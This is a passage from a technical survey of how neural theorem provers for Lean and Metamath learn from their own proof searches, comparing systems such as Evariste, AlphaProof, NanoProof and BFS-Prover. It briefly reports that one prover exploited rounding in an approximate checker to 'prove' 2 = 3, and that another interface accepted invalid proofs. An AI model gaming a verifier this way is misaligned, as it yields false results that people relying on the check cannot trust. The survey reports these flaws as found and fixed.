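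The AlphaZero-style target did worse on Metamath than not training on searches at all, by 9.4 points on validation theorems and 1.4 on test theorems. Many goals in a proof search have no proof. At such a goal, the search's distribution over tactics reflects only the predictions of the policy and the critic, and the AlphaZero-style target trains the policy to repeat them. In the Hex experiments of Anthony and colleagues, a network did gain strength by learning the search's whole distribution over moves, but every position in Hex leads to a win or a loss.

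That explanation remains a guess, because the AlphaZero-style target differs from the others in two ways. It includes unproved goals, and it trains the policy on a distribution over tactics instead of the one tactic the proof used. To separate the two effects, someone would have to train a policy on the search's distribution only at goals in a finished proof. The runner-up tactics may turn out to be worth learning.

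Results for the five targets also vary much less on the Metamath test set, from 54.4% to 58.8%, than on the validation set, from 51.6% to 68.6%. The model practiced on the validation statements, though without seeing human proofs of them, and never practiced on the test statements. The Equations identities were also practice problems, so the large advantage of minimal proofs appears only on statements the model had already tried many times.

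On new theorems, training on minimal proofs of the theorem beat training on the AlphaZero-style target by 3.0 points, or about 30 theorems out of 1,000. Lample and colleagues trained and evaluated each version once and gave no error bars. With 1,000 theorems, chance in which theorems were selected is enough to give each score a standard error of about 1.6 points. The results therefore don't show whether a policy should learn from every solved goal or only from the theorem's own proof, especially since the version that scores higher on the validation set scores lower on the test set.

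### A different meaning of "shortest"

In Lean, the choice of what to minimize affects how much of the work the policy does itself. A proof with few steps may leave most of the work to automated tactics such as `simp` and `linarith`. Lample and colleagues worried that the model would rely on these tactics and never learn the underlying arguments. They compared a model trained on the shallowest proofs with one trained on the fastest-running proofs.

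After three days of training, the model trained on fast proofs had solved 50.4% of the miniF2F validation problems at least once, against 47.5% for the other. It also used simple tactics far more. On the paper's frequency scale, rewriting with a named fact went from 20 to 65 and applying a named lemma from 11 to 35, while `simp` fell from 62 to 38 and `linarith` didn't change. The policy was evidently choosing some facts that it would otherwise have left to Lean's automation, because its training favored proofs that spell out those choices. This is almost the reverse of Thor, where the model was trained to leave the choice of facts to Sledgehammer.

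### How much the critic contributes

Lample and colleagues also ran versions with no critic, in which the search gave every open goal a value of 0.5 but still tracked which goals it had solved or ruled out. Another version followed GPT-f's approach and trained the critic to output 1 for solved goals and 0 for all others, including open goals.

| | Metamath validation | Metamath test | Equations |
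|---|---|---|---|
| Critic with graded targets | 68.6% | 57.4% | 78.1% |
| Critic with targets of 0 or 1 | 67.6% | 57.4% | 63.1% |
| No critic | 64.8% | 52.2% | 65.6% |

On the Metamath test set, removing the critic lowered performance by 5.2 points, a larger drop than the one from replacing minimal proofs with the AlphaZero-style target. On Equations, a critic that treated all unfinished goals as hopeless performed slightly worse than no critic. A long proof consists mostly of unfinished goals until its last steps, so such a critic makes the search less likely to continue.

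Removing the critic also removed its training from the shared network, which was the policy's only exposure to failed branches. If learning to recognize dead ends also improves the policy's proposals, the 5.2-point gain includes that benefit as well as better guidance of the search. Running the fully trained network with its critic switched off would show how much of the gain comes from guidance.

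### Training compared with repeated search

To find out whether the gains came from training or just from many attempts, Lample and colleagues compared the full loop with a fixed model that made as many attempts. On Metamath validation theorems, the fixed model levelled off at 66%, while the model that kept training passed 74% after seven days. On Equations, the fixed model never exceeded 36%, and the largest training run reached 91.3%, or 146 of the 160 identities. OpenAI had to extrapolate its control to an equal amount of compute, whereas here the fixed model made the extra attempts.

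The paper also compares how often the searching programs received the latest model. In Equations, updates every five minutes worked better than hourly updates, which worked better than updates every six hours. The longer intervals resemble expert iteration in rounds. With frequent updates, a newly found proof can help with a harder identity later the same day. Some of the later proofs were very long, including a 117-step proof of an identity about tan(3x).

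The comparison on Equations favors the loop because the starting model had seen only random theorems, which look quite unlike textbook identities, so it had a lot to gain from practice. The 91.3% also doesn't measure how the final model would do on identities it had never tried. The full-sized Metamath run does include a test on theorems the model had never tried. Each attempt in the next table is again a full tree search, this time with up to 10,000 expansions.

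| Metamath | Validation, pass@8 | Validation, pass@32 | Test, pass@8 | Test, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on searches | 61.0% | 65.4% | 55.8% | 61.2% |
| After | 81.0% | 81.2% | 65.6% | 72.4% |

(One version of the paper describes the rise from 55.8% to 65.6% as pass@32 in its text, but its table of results has both figures under pass@8.)

The trained model had practiced on the validation theorems, and extra searches barely helped it prove more of them. If it did not prove a theorem within eight searches, it rarely did within 32. Its cumulative pass rate was 82.6%, so the final model could re-prove nearly everything any earlier version had proved. For these theorems, the network had learned what the searches found, though it still needed a search to produce the proofs.

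On new theorems, by contrast, going from eight searches to 32 added 6.8 points after training, slightly more than the 5.4 it added before, so training had not made further search less useful. Training also helped more here than in OpenAI's Mathlib experiments. The trained model with eight searches proved more test theorems than the starting model with 32, whereas OpenAI's trained model with one search proved fewer than its first model with eight.

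The gains in Lean were smaller. With 64 searches per problem, the starting model proved 35.3% of the miniF2F test problems and the best trained model proved 41.0%, a difference of 14 problems out of 244. OpenAI's final model had scored 36.6%, also with 64 searches. But Lample and colleagues allowed 5,000 expansions per search, about ten times as many as OpenAI, which helps explain why their starting model came so close to OpenAI's final one. The gains from training soon slowed. In the run that trained on OpenAI's 327 exercises, the test score was 38.9% after one day and 40.6% after seven, or four more problems.

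### What shortest proofs can teach about searching

Evariste's policy receives only the current goal as input when it proposes a tactic. The search program uses visit counts and average values to decide when to try t₂ after t₁ has done poorly, but it does not pass them to the policy. If the search returns to a goal after a failure, the policy receives the same input as the first time, so it cannot learn a rule such as "this approach has failed twice, so try another". Training on failed branches would not change that unless the policy's input also included a record of the earlier attempts.

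The policy can still learn to avoid many mistakes that the search made. When training raises the probability of the right tactic, the wrong ones become less likely, even though the policy never sees an example marked as wrong. The policy also learns from minimal proofs to choose among reasonable tactics better than the search did, because the training data contain only the tactics that led to the shortest proof, which the search could not identify in advance.

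Kripner and Straka still use this kind of hindsight in 2026. Before training, their prover NanoProof tests each step of a proof and removes the unnecessary ones. In a representative run, this shortened 59% of the proofs longer than one tactic.

A policy trained only on minimal proofs gets little practice with the goals that follow a valid but unhelpful tactic, because minimal proofs seldom contain them. Training on every solved goal covers some of these goals, which might be why it worked better on Equations, where many valid steps don't help the proof. It also provides more examples, and that may be the whole explanation.

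As with OpenAI's prover, there is no score for Evariste's raw policy, so we do not know how much of the improvement comes from the policy.

The loop also trains the policy on any faulty proof that the checker accepts. An early version of Equations used approximate arithmetic to check expressions without variables, and the model learned to prove anything, including 2 = 3. It repeatedly applied the exponential function to both sides, with a change of sign, until both were so close to zero that the computer rounded them to 0 and the checker accepted 0 = 0. The model's success rate rose to 100%. Lample and colleagues fixed the problem by limiting these checks to rational numbers, which the computer can handle exactly.

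### ABEL

In *ABEL* (2024), Gloeckle, Limperg and colleagues brought the method to Lean 4, the current version of the language. In an online discussion among Lean users, also titled *ABEL*, Gloeckle (2024) described the system as a re-creation of HyperTree Proof Search with larger language models, faster software and a Mathlib that had doubled in size. An interface built on Aesop, a Lean automation tool, separates independent goals so that the search can work on each one alone.

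ABEL attempted only a few hundred statements in training, yet Gloeckle and colleagues report results comparable to the best provers of the time. Gloeckle ranked it slightly below DeepSeek-Prover and InternLM2-StepProver but thought it had probably used much less compute, although neither team had published its figure.

Gloeckle also regards this kind of training as a way of running a prover, rather than as preparation for using one. The user submits all the theorems that need proofs, lets the system search and learn for some hours, and collects the proofs it finds. The cumulative pass rate is the right measure for that purpose, and it doesn't matter whether the final policy could prove any of the theorems again. A user who wants a model for new problems needs the policy to keep what it learned, and Evariste's results suggest that it keeps far more about the theorems it practiced on than it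 can apply to others.

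## AlphaProof and its open re-implementation

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on about 80 million statements, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025), compared with a few hundred for ABEL. AlphaProof uses much the same training loop as Evariste, but it also tries to disprove statements and can keep training while it works on a single hard problem.

### Eighty million statements

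Eighty million Lean statements are too many to write by hand. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes fine-tuning Gemini, the company's general language model, to translate problems in ordinary language into Lean. The team started with about a million problems, or roughly 80 Lean versions of each if both figures refer to the same collection.

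Machine translation into Lean makes mistakes. If the translator leaves out the condition that x is positive, for example, the Lean statement may be false and therefore impossible to prove. AlphaProof can still learn from a false statement if it proves the negation. Hubert and colleagues set the system to attempt a disproof half of the time. Each disproof gives the policy new training examples and removes a false statement from the pool.

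AlphaProof's matchmaker chooses which statement the prover attempts next. Kripner and Straka, who copied it for NanoProof, explain that it favors theorems at the edge of the prover's current ability. In AlphaProof's settings, a statement the system hasn't settled after eight attempts is a tenth as likely to be chosen as one it proves only some of the time. A statement it has proved twelve times in a row is a thousandth as likely, and a disproved statement is never attempted again. OpenAI's researchers had to supply problems of graded difficulty themselves, whereas the matchmaker uses the prover's own results to sort a huge collection of ungraded problems.

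AlphaProof also adjusts how much it searches for a proof of each statement. It starts with 250 simulations (passes of Monte Carlo tree search) and allows 17% more after each failure, up to a limit of 16,000, which it reaches after 27 failures. Easy statements therefore need little search, while hard ones get up to 64 times the initial amount and can provide training examples that a short search would have missed.

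The main training run had a million steps, with 4,096 examples in each. A tenth of the examples came from human proofs in Mathlib, and the rest came from a store of up to 60 million goal-tactic pairs from AlphaProof's own searches. The last round of OpenAI's loop used about the same proportion of self-generated data.

### How the search depends on the policy

AlphaProof's network has three billion parameters, about four times as many as OpenAI's 2022 model. It proposes six tactics for each goal. Its search, like Evariste's, builds an AND-OR tree, in which the prover needs only one successful tactic for a goal (OR) but has to prove every goal that the tactic leaves (AND).

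Six tactics per goal is very few. If none of them works, a search that never asks for more can't prove the goal, however long it runs. AlphaProof therefore uses progressive sampling, which means that the search asks the policy for more tactics at goals it visits often. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, spell out the rule for an open prover that they modelled on AlphaProof. The search requests a new batch of tactics at a goal whenever

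M ≤ C · N^α

where N is the number of visits to the goal and M is the number of batches so far. AlphaProof's settings are C = 0.01 and α = 0.6. If it counts in the same way, the policy supplies six tactics on the first visit, six more after about 2,150 visits, and further batches after about 6,800 and 13,400. Even a search of 16,000 simulations would then try at most 24 tactics on the original theorem, and most goals deeper in the tree would only ever get six.

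The policy's preferences among these tactics have little effect on the search. In the earlier scoring example, the policy gave tactic A eight times the probability of tactic B, and the search used those probabilities directly. Wang and colleagues first flatten the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/150, which leaves A with only 1.4% more weight than B. The AlphaProof paper lists a similar setting, 200. However, a likely tactic tends to appear several times among the six samples, and in REAP each copy adds to its weight.

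The policy contributes mainly by determining which tactics the search tries. A longer search can find better combinations of those tactics, but it is unlikely to find a step that the policy almost never proposes.

### Training on one problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof changes the policy instead of just searching for longer. It uses test-time reinforcement learning, which generates variants of the problem (millions, according to Hubert and colleagues) and runs the training loop on them.

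The triangle inequality from the 1964 Olympiad shows why this could help. OpenAI's model proved it by giving `nlinarith` the hints that the squares of b − a, c − b and a − c are not negative. Suppose a variant adds the condition a = b. The inequality then simplifies to

c(a − c)² ≥ 0

and the only square needed is that of a − c. A policy that almost never suggests all three squares together might still hit on this one. After training on the easier proof, it is more likely to suggest the same square for the original problem, and variants with b = c or a = c can teach it the others. (This is an invented illustration, not one of AlphaProof's own variants.)

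The method resembles Gloeckle's idea of training as a way to run a prover, except that here the whole training run is devoted to one theorem. Searches on the variants start at 125 simulations, and the number doubles after each failure. A quarter of the training data comes from Mathlib and the main run, presumably so that the network doesn't lose its general skills while it specializes.

AlphaProof uses an extremely large amount of compute. According to figures Kripner and Straka collected, its main reinforcement learning took 80,000 TPU-days (one TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day). Translating the problems took another 100,000. The largest test-time budget is 500 TPU-days per problem, so 160 problems at that budget use as much compute as the main training run.

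### The 2024 Olympiad

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program for geometry, were tested on the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. People translated the problems into formal language by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems.

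The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave all four solutions full marks. The total was 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each. The programs solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for the others. During that time, AlphaProof trained on variants of the contest problems.

Some Olympiad problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, such as all the numbers with a certain property. Lean can check a proof only once the statement includes a proposed answer. Google DeepMind says that AlphaProof generates candidate solutions and then tries to prove or disprove them, and it credits part of the team with separate, informal systems for determining final answers. The medal-level score therefore reflects several kinds of work besides the policy's: human translation, proposed answers, days of search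 and new training on each hard problem. (AlphaProof Nexus, a 2026 system that Aarhus University describes as AI agents writing proofs in Lean, divides the work differently again.)

### Longer searches and further training

Hubert and colleagues also tested AlphaProof on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, a North American university competition. The next table shows the share of problems it solved with four different amounts of compute per problem. AlphaProof used tree search with the main network for the two smaller amounts and test-time reinforcement learning for the two larger ones.

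| Problems | Search, 2 TPU-minutes | Search, 12 TPU-hours | Test-time learning, 50 TPU-days | Test-time learning, 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| IMO combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| IMO number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
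| Putnam geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| Putnam number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |

Increasing the search budget 360-fold, from two TPU-minutes to twelve TPU-hours, added 22.7 points on IMO number theory but only 8.3 in algebra and 2.3 in combinatorics. Number theory seems to include many problems where the policy proposes the necessary tactics and the search needs only more time to combine them. In combinatorics, neither a longer search nor test-time learning helped much, which fits the two problems that AlphaProof left unsolved at the contest.

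It is harder to say whether test-time learning is a better use of computing than more search. Going from 12 TPU-hours to 50 TPU-days changes the method and also multiplies the budget by 100, and the table has no result for a search of 50 TPU-days. As a rough estimate, if each tenfold increase in search kept adding as many points as before, a search of that size would solve about 60% of the IMO algebra problems, 15% of the combinatorics problems and 79% of the number theory problems. Test-time learning did better than that in algebra and combinatorics but worse in number theory. The estimate favors search, though, because the gains from a longer search usually shrink.

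The Putnam linear algebra results are the clearest sign that search and test-time learning do different things. Increasing search 360-fold added 0.2 points, while test-time learning added 11.1 points at 50 TPU-days and another 11.1 at 500. We'd expect this if those problems depend on steps that the main policy rarely proposes. However, the last three scores are consistent with a set of only 18 problems, so the whole rise may amount to four problems.

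The Putnam geometry results look odd because the score rises from 4.3% to 39.5% and then falls when the budget grows a hundredfold. The number theory score at 12 TPU-hours is also 39.5%, so one of the two may be a copying error.

All of these scores come from tree search, even at two TPU-minutes, so none of them measures the raw policy. Every search also starts from the network at the end of its main training. The table therefore shows how much a finished prover gains from more search or more training. Measuring how much search the main training made unnecessary would require testing earlier versions of the network with the same budgets.

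### NanoProof

AlphaProof's code and training data are not public, nor is ABEL's data or any working version of Evariste. Kripner and Straka built NanoProof to fill this gap. It follows AlphaProof's design on a much smaller scale and comes with its data, code and trained weights.

Kripner and Straka first had to prepare human proofs for this kind of search. People write Lean proofs compactly, often with one proof nested inside another or several rewrites in a single command. Their program breaks these proofs into small steps, arranges the steps as a tree, and records each goal's distance from the end of its proof. It converted 92,927 proofs from Mathlib.

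NanoProof's network has about one billion parameters. It was trained from scratch on 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical text and code, then on 258,000 human proof steps. In the loop that followed, it trained on about 97,000 machine-translated statements, with 64 simulations per search, for 45 hours on four accelerator chips.

The system gets a reward of −d for a proof whose longest branch has d tactics. The induction proof of n + k ≤ m + k has four tactics, but its longest branch has three, so its reward is −3. A proof with nine tactics gets −9 if they form a single line, but −5 if the first tactic splits the problem into two parts that take four tactics each. Dividing a problem into independent parts therefore raises the reward, even if it saves no tactics. The policy learns to prefer such splits indirectly, by training on proofs from a search that favors goals for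 which the critic predicts a high reward.

Kripner and Straka's program removes unnecessary steps from a proof before training. It drops a tactic and runs the next one directly on the earlier goal. If the rest of the branch still works, the program leaves the tactic out and starts again from the top, because removing one step can make another removable. In one example, the search proved x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) with 30 tactics, including one that cites facts about sines and cosines, but three tactics were enough. Without the shortening, the critic would have learned that the theorem needs a proof 30 tactics deep.

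Like Evariste, NanoProof exposed a flaw in its checker. An earlier version of the program that connects it to Lean did not send every step to the kernel, and it accepted 12 incorrect proofs that the prover generated for validation problems. Lean itself rejects these proofs. Kripner and Straka now check every finished proof separately as ordinary Lean code.

The final model scored 50.8% on the miniF2F test problems at pass@16, where each attempt is a tree search with 512 simulations. Evariste's best score on the Lean 3 version of these problems was 41.0%, with 64 longer searches. Kripner and Straka estimate that NanoProof needed about a ninetieth of Evariste's computing and less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's. Their figure for NanoProof excludes translating the practice problems, which other researchers had already done. AlphaProof's translation took more computing than its main reinforcement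 learning, but even without it, AlphaProof used about 42,000 times as much computing as NanoProof.

It isn't clear which parts of the design matter. Kripner and Straka tested removing only one of their additions, which forces more variety in the first token of each tactic. It is meant to reduce repeated samples of the same tactic, which left 32% of goals with fewer choices than intended, and it raised the validation score by 2.0 points with 16 simulations. They did not test removing proof shortening or their rule against returning to an earlier goal, which rejected 18% of otherwise valid tactics. They also did not compare the depth reward with one based on total length. Lample and colleagues' results with minimal proofs give some reason to expect that shortening helps, but their large gains were on theorems already used in training.

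### How much search the trained policy still needs

Kripner and Straka plot NanoProof's success rate on miniF2F over the course of training, with a separate curve for each number of simulations. This kind of plot is the closest thing to a direct public measure of how much search a policy replaces. If the network needs 256 simulations to reach a certain success rate before the training loop and only 16 after it, training has replaced a sixteenfold increase in search. If the curves for small and large budgets move closer together, extra search is helping less than before. If they rise in parallel, search remains as useful as it was, which is roughly what happened with Evariste on new Metamath theorems.

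Kripner and Straka averaged the curves over three training runs. At the end of training, with 256 simulations, the runs scored between 51.2% and 51.6% on the validation problems, so chance differences between runs were small. The curves don't measure the raw policy, because even a search with few simulations can choose among several tactics at each goal.

Wang and colleagues give more detailed figures for their own network, Reaper-1, which has 1.7 billion parameters and started from Qwen3, an existing language model. After training on human proofs, it went through five stages of the loop on about 25,000 competition problems, with up to 8,192 simulations per search. The loop took 60 A100 GPU-days, compared with about 2,000 for OpenAI's full run in 2022. The next table compares three versions of the network on the miniF2F test problems, with 32 searches per problem and 8,192 simulations per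 search. The rows about simulations, trees and proofs cover the 151 problems that all three versions solved.

| | Before the loop | After four stages | After five stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 244 | 152 | 191 | 195 |
| Median simulations in the successful search | 922 | 2 | 2 |
| Median size of its search tree | 901 nodes | 3 nodes | 3 nodes |
| Mean proof length | 21.7 steps | 11.2 steps | 5.2 steps |
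| Median length of a step in the proof | 19 characters | 23 characters | 66 characters |
| Steps run in Lean, all problems | 24.6 million | 18.0 million | 6.0 million |
| Lean running time, all problems | 699 hours | 1,067 hours | 805 hours |

The fall from 922 simulations to two is the strongest evidence so far that training can replace search. On at least half of these problems, the trained policy proposes a working tactic almost immediately, so little search is needed. However, these are the easier problems, since the network could already solve them before the loop.

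The policy could still be much weaker on its own than with search, as in the earlier five-step example, because the search samples six steps at each goal. Wang and colleagues don't report a score for a single sample without search.

Wang and colleagues also tested the final network with smaller search budgets. With 512 simulations per search, it solved 188 problems, seven fewer than with 8,192 and 36 more than the network from before the loop solved with 8,192. On Mathlib, OpenAI's eight rounds had helped less than an eightfold increase in search. Extra searches also help Reaper-1 less than they did before the loop. Going from eight to 32 searches per problem added 18 solved problems before the loop and four after it. Fewer problems remained unsolved after training, but the gain also fell as a share of unsolved problems, from about 16% to 8%.

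### Smaller trees, longer steps

Some of the search that the prover no longer does now happens inside Lean. Between the fourth and fifth stages, the typical proof step nearly tripled in length. The policy had learned to combine several operations in one command, for instance by stating an intermediate claim, proving it and simplifying all remaining goals. By the end, the prover ran a quarter as many steps in Lean as before the loop, but their total running time was 15% higher.

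Wang and colleagues trace this to the way their system measures proofs. Each step counts as one unit, however much it contains, so the search favors proofs with a few large steps. Lample and colleagues had the same concern in 2022, when they chose the fastest proofs for Lean instead of the shallowest. Wang and colleagues now suggest counting running time or text length as well. NanoProof also rewards shallow proofs, but its policy can fit much less work into each step because it limits tactics to 24 tokens, compared with up to 1,024 for Reaper-1.

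Packing more into each step can't explain the whole change. After four stages, the median tree had already shrunk to three nodes, while the typical step was only four characters longer than at the start. Over those stages, the policy went from calling Lean's automated tactics in 25.5% of steps to 32.9%, and it learned to split problems into cases earlier. Total running time in Lean rose by about half. So the policy was making better choices, but some of them handed a goal to a solver that runs its own search.

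In the fifth stage, the share of steps that introduce an intermediate claim or definition rose from 15.9% to 35.3%. This matters because tree search cannot easily replace a policy that picks useful lemmas, and OpenAI's models had proposed mostly shallow ones. Wang and colleagues compare two proofs that the sum of the first n cubes equals the square of the sum of the first n positive integers. The fourth-stage network repeatedly rearranges the same algebra and starts a second induction partway through. The later network uses the induction hypothesis immediately, rewrites the sum in closed form and finishes by treating even and odd numbers separately. In this one example, the later proof does more than combine the steps of the earlier one.

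Wang and colleagues also switched off the critic in the fully trained system, a test that was missing for Evariste. The system still solved 193 problems, compared with 195 with the critic, although its proofs were about one step longer on average. The critic may have mattered more during training, when it helped the search find proofs to learn from, or it may matter more in searches with fewer simulations.

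Replacing the separate model that selects library facts had a larger effect than cutting the search to a sixteenth, which reduced the number of solved problems by only seven. This model has eight billion parameters, more than four times as many as Reaper-1, and selects eight possibly useful facts for each goal before the policy writes anything. It was not trained in the loop. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with one of Lean's rule-based selectors, the number of solved problems fell from 195 to 185. With another, it fell to 165. Part of the loss may come from the policy having adapted to the original selector.

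## Step-provers with simpler search: InternLM2.5-StepProver and BFS-Prover

Reaper-1 solved almost as many problems with its critic switched off, so a good policy may depend less on search than AlphaProof's design suggests. Two earlier provers, each with seven billion parameters, give conflicting evidence. InternLM2.5-StepProver did much better with a critic, but BFS-Prover later outscored it using plain best-first search, without a critic or Monte Carlo tree search.

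### InternLM2.5-StepProver

In *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran expert iteration on Lean-Workbook-Plus, a set of about 82,000 machine-translated problems. The first round allowed at most 10 expansions per problem, and later rounds raised the limit to 2,000. The system tried to disprove statements as well as prove them. After settling a problem, it returned to it only to look for shorter proofs. By the end it had proved 10,880 statements and disproved 3,195, together 17% of the set.

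This took 21,364 processor-days, of which only 1.5% went to problems the system solved. The number of solved problems fell roughly exponentially with proof length, and also with the processor time needed per proof, at least between about 10,000 and 30,000 seconds. Wu and colleagues call these trends log-linear. If they continue, each extra hour of search per problem will yield fewer new proofs than the hour before.

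The critic learned from pairs of goals. Some pairs came from the same successful proof, and the critic learned to score the goal nearer the end higher. Others combined a goal on the successful path with one from a different tactic, tried at the same point, that had not led to a proof. Failed branches therefore influenced the critic but not the policy, as in Evariste. Unlike Evariste's policy, this one received the earlier tactics in the current branch as input, but it had no record of what the search had tried in other branches.

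Without the critic, the search ordered partial proofs by the average log-probability of their tactics. Wu and colleagues found that this search seldom produced deep proofs. Its proofs averaged 1.66 steps, compared with 4.44 for critic-guided searches. The next table shows the share of miniF2F test problems solved with and without the critic. Each search had up to 600 expansions of 32 tactics, and in the last column half of the searches used the critic.

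| Searches per problem | Policy's probabilities only | Half with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.6% | 58.5% |
| 16 | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| 64 | 59.2% | 63.8% |
| 256 | 59.4% | 65.9% |

Increasing the number of searches from 64 to 256 added almost nothing without the critic and 2.1 points with it. Some of this benefit may come from variety, because two ways of ordering the search will miss different problems. There is no result for searches that all used the critic, which would help separate the effect of its guidance from that of variety.

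The proofs may also be shallow simply because the search tries too many tactics per goal to go deep in 600 expansions. If all 32 tactics at each goal were valid and led to different goals, there would be 1,024 goals after two steps and 32,768 after three, and the search could visit only a small fraction of them. Sampling fewer tactics per goal would let the same search go deeper.

### BFS-Prover

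*BFS-Prover* (2025) describes a ByteDance prover that samples only two tactics per goal. It has no critic and ranks partial proofs by the policy's probabilities, with a correction for length. Without the correction, a partial proof of two tactics with probability 0.1 each (product 0.01) would rank above one of ten tactics with probability 0.5 each (product about 0.001), even though every tactic in the longer one is more likely.

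Before each round of expert iteration, the ByteDance team runs beam search, which keeps the policy's most likely tactics instead of sampling at random. They remove the problems beam search solves, so the new training data and the more compute-intensive searches concentrate on harder ones.

Unlike OpenAI's and Evariste's policies, this one also learns from tactics that Lean rejects. The team pairs each rejected tactic with one that worked at the same goal. Direct preference optimization then trains the policy on these pairs, making the working tactic more likely relative to the rejected one. However, Lean's errors identify only invalid tactics, not valid steps that lead to a dead end, like the detour through m in the induction example.

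Over the rounds, the average length of the proofs BFS-Prover found rose from 10.2 to 16.7 tactics, and its policy moved from very short tactics towards medium-length ones. OpenAI's proofs had become shorter during training, but its prover kept attempting the same theorems. BFS-Prover removed the easy problems first, so its longer proofs may reflect harder problems. Either way, log-probability search can reach deep proofs when it samples few tactics per goal.

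BFS-Prover solved 70.8% of the miniF2F test problems with 2,048 searches per problem, which allowed up to about 2.5 million tactics for each. InternLM2.5-StepProver solved 65.9% with a tactic limit twice as high. For a single search per problem, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving Hinges on Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, measured 55.5% for BFS-Prover with up to 1,200 tactics and 47.3% for InternLM2.5-StepProver with up to 19,200.

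*BFS-Prover* presents its result as evidence that a prover can reach the highest scores without a critic or Monte Carlo tree search. But it compares complete systems with different policies and training data, so the comparisons don't show whether BFS-Prover's policy would have solved more problems with a different search method. Running more searches did raise its score, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their number.

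### One policy, several kinds of search

Li, Du and colleagues (2024) give a cleaner comparison in *HunyuanProver*, from Tencent. They tested several search methods on successive versions of the same policy, which had gone through more than ten rounds of expert iteration. Of their two critics, one estimated how many tactics remained in the proof, and the other, used with Monte Carlo tree search, estimated whether a goal would lead to a proof. The table gives the number of miniF2F test problems solved, out of 244.

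| Policy version | Best-first, no critic | Best-first, critic | Monte Carlo tree search, critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 149 | not tested | 152 |
| 14 | 153 | 160 | 162 |
| 16 | 158 | 167 | not tested |

Adding a critic to best-first search solved seven more problems with version 14 of the policy and nine more with version 16. The critic's benefit did not appear to shrink as the policy improved, although the policy itself gained only five problems between these versions. Monte Carlo tree search solved only two more problems than best-first search with a critic, and the two methods used different critics. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having a critic, and little from the more elaborate search.

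Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving*, compared best-first search with Monte Carlo tree search, using the same policy, 256 tactics per theorem and no separate critic. Best-first search proved 23.8% of 458 theorems and Monte Carlo tree search proved 20.3%. With so few tactics, Monte Carlo tree search had little chance to collect useful statistics, and its value estimates came from the policy's own probabilities. The result is therefore little evidence about systems such as *Aristotle*, which combines Monte Carlo tree search with a learned critic.

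A critic also helped on ordinary library theorems. In *LeanProgress*, George, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to predict the number of remaining steps and combined its predictions with the policy's probabilities. This raised an existing prover's score on Mathlib theorems from 41.4% by 3.8 percentage points, with most of the improvement on longer proofs. The predictor was right 75.8% of the time when its input included the earlier tactics and 62.5% of the time with the current goal alone, so the earlier tactics evidently add useful information.

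Liang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *MPS-Prover*, found that a critic can favor the same kind of tactic repeatedly, so that the search gets stuck. Their prover keeps up to four goals at each stage. The critic picks one, and three hand-written rules pick the others. The first rule gives priority to tactics that usually change a proof substantially, such as induction, the second gives priority to goals with few separate cases, and the third picks the goal with the shortest text.

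With all four methods, MPS-Prover solved 177 miniF2F test problems. Replacing the critic's choice with a random one reduced this to 164, while replacing any one of the rules, even the preference for short text, reduced it to between 172 and 174. With roughly equal compute, one search using all four methods solved 165 problems, and four best-first searches using only the critic solved 162. A search can therefore improve on the policy's and the critic's judgment just by spreading its choices.

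After 26 rounds of expert iteration, Liang and colleagues removed every theorem with a proof of three steps or fewer. This cut the training data by about 40%, but the prover solved one more problem than it did with the full data. The policy had evidently stopped learning much from the easy proofs. It also still trained on similar problems, because the final steps of longer proofs resemble easy ones.

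### BFS-Prover-V2: restarting a stalled loop

BFS-Prover's successor, described in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), kept the simple search but changed the training. The researchers found that a prover's performance stops improving after many rounds because it becomes very good at certain kinds of proof and stops trying others. They used about three million formal statements and ran about ten million searches in each round, so a shortage of data was probably not the main problem.

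Xin and colleagues' first remedy is to filter individual tactics by the probability the policy assigns them. They train the policy only on the middle of the range, removing very likely tactics, which it has already learned, and very unlikely ones. In the cases they examined, the unlikely tactics were often poor choices that happened to work, such as a powerful tactic with many unnecessary arguments on a simple goal.

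This filter may also remove some of the most valuable tactics a search finds, because good tactics that the policy almost never proposes add the most to what it has already learned. Lai and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach. They had BFS-Prover generate up to 32 different tactics at each goal, including ones it rarely generates, and trained a new model on the valid results, whether or not they belonged to a finished proof. In a single search with four tactics per goal, the new model solved 56.6% of the miniF2F test problems, about one percentage point more than BFS-Prover had with two tactics per goal. Training on unlikely tactics therefore did no obvious harm, even though many steps in the training data did not lead to a proof.

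If the loop stalls despite the filter, Xin and colleagues start again with a new model:

1. The current best prover solves all the earlier problems again, often with shorter and more direct proofs.
2. A stricter version of the filter removes most of the steps in these new proofs.
3. A fresh copy of the original pretrained model trains on what remains, and the old training data is thrown away.

OpenAI had also started each round from its base model, but kept the data from earlier rounds. In BFS-Prover-V2, the new model does worse at first, but after re-entering the loop it recovers and passes the old model's best score. Xin and colleagues attribute this to the new model's more varied proposals. They show no control run that continued training the old model on the cleaner data, so the improvement may come from better proofs rather than from the restart.

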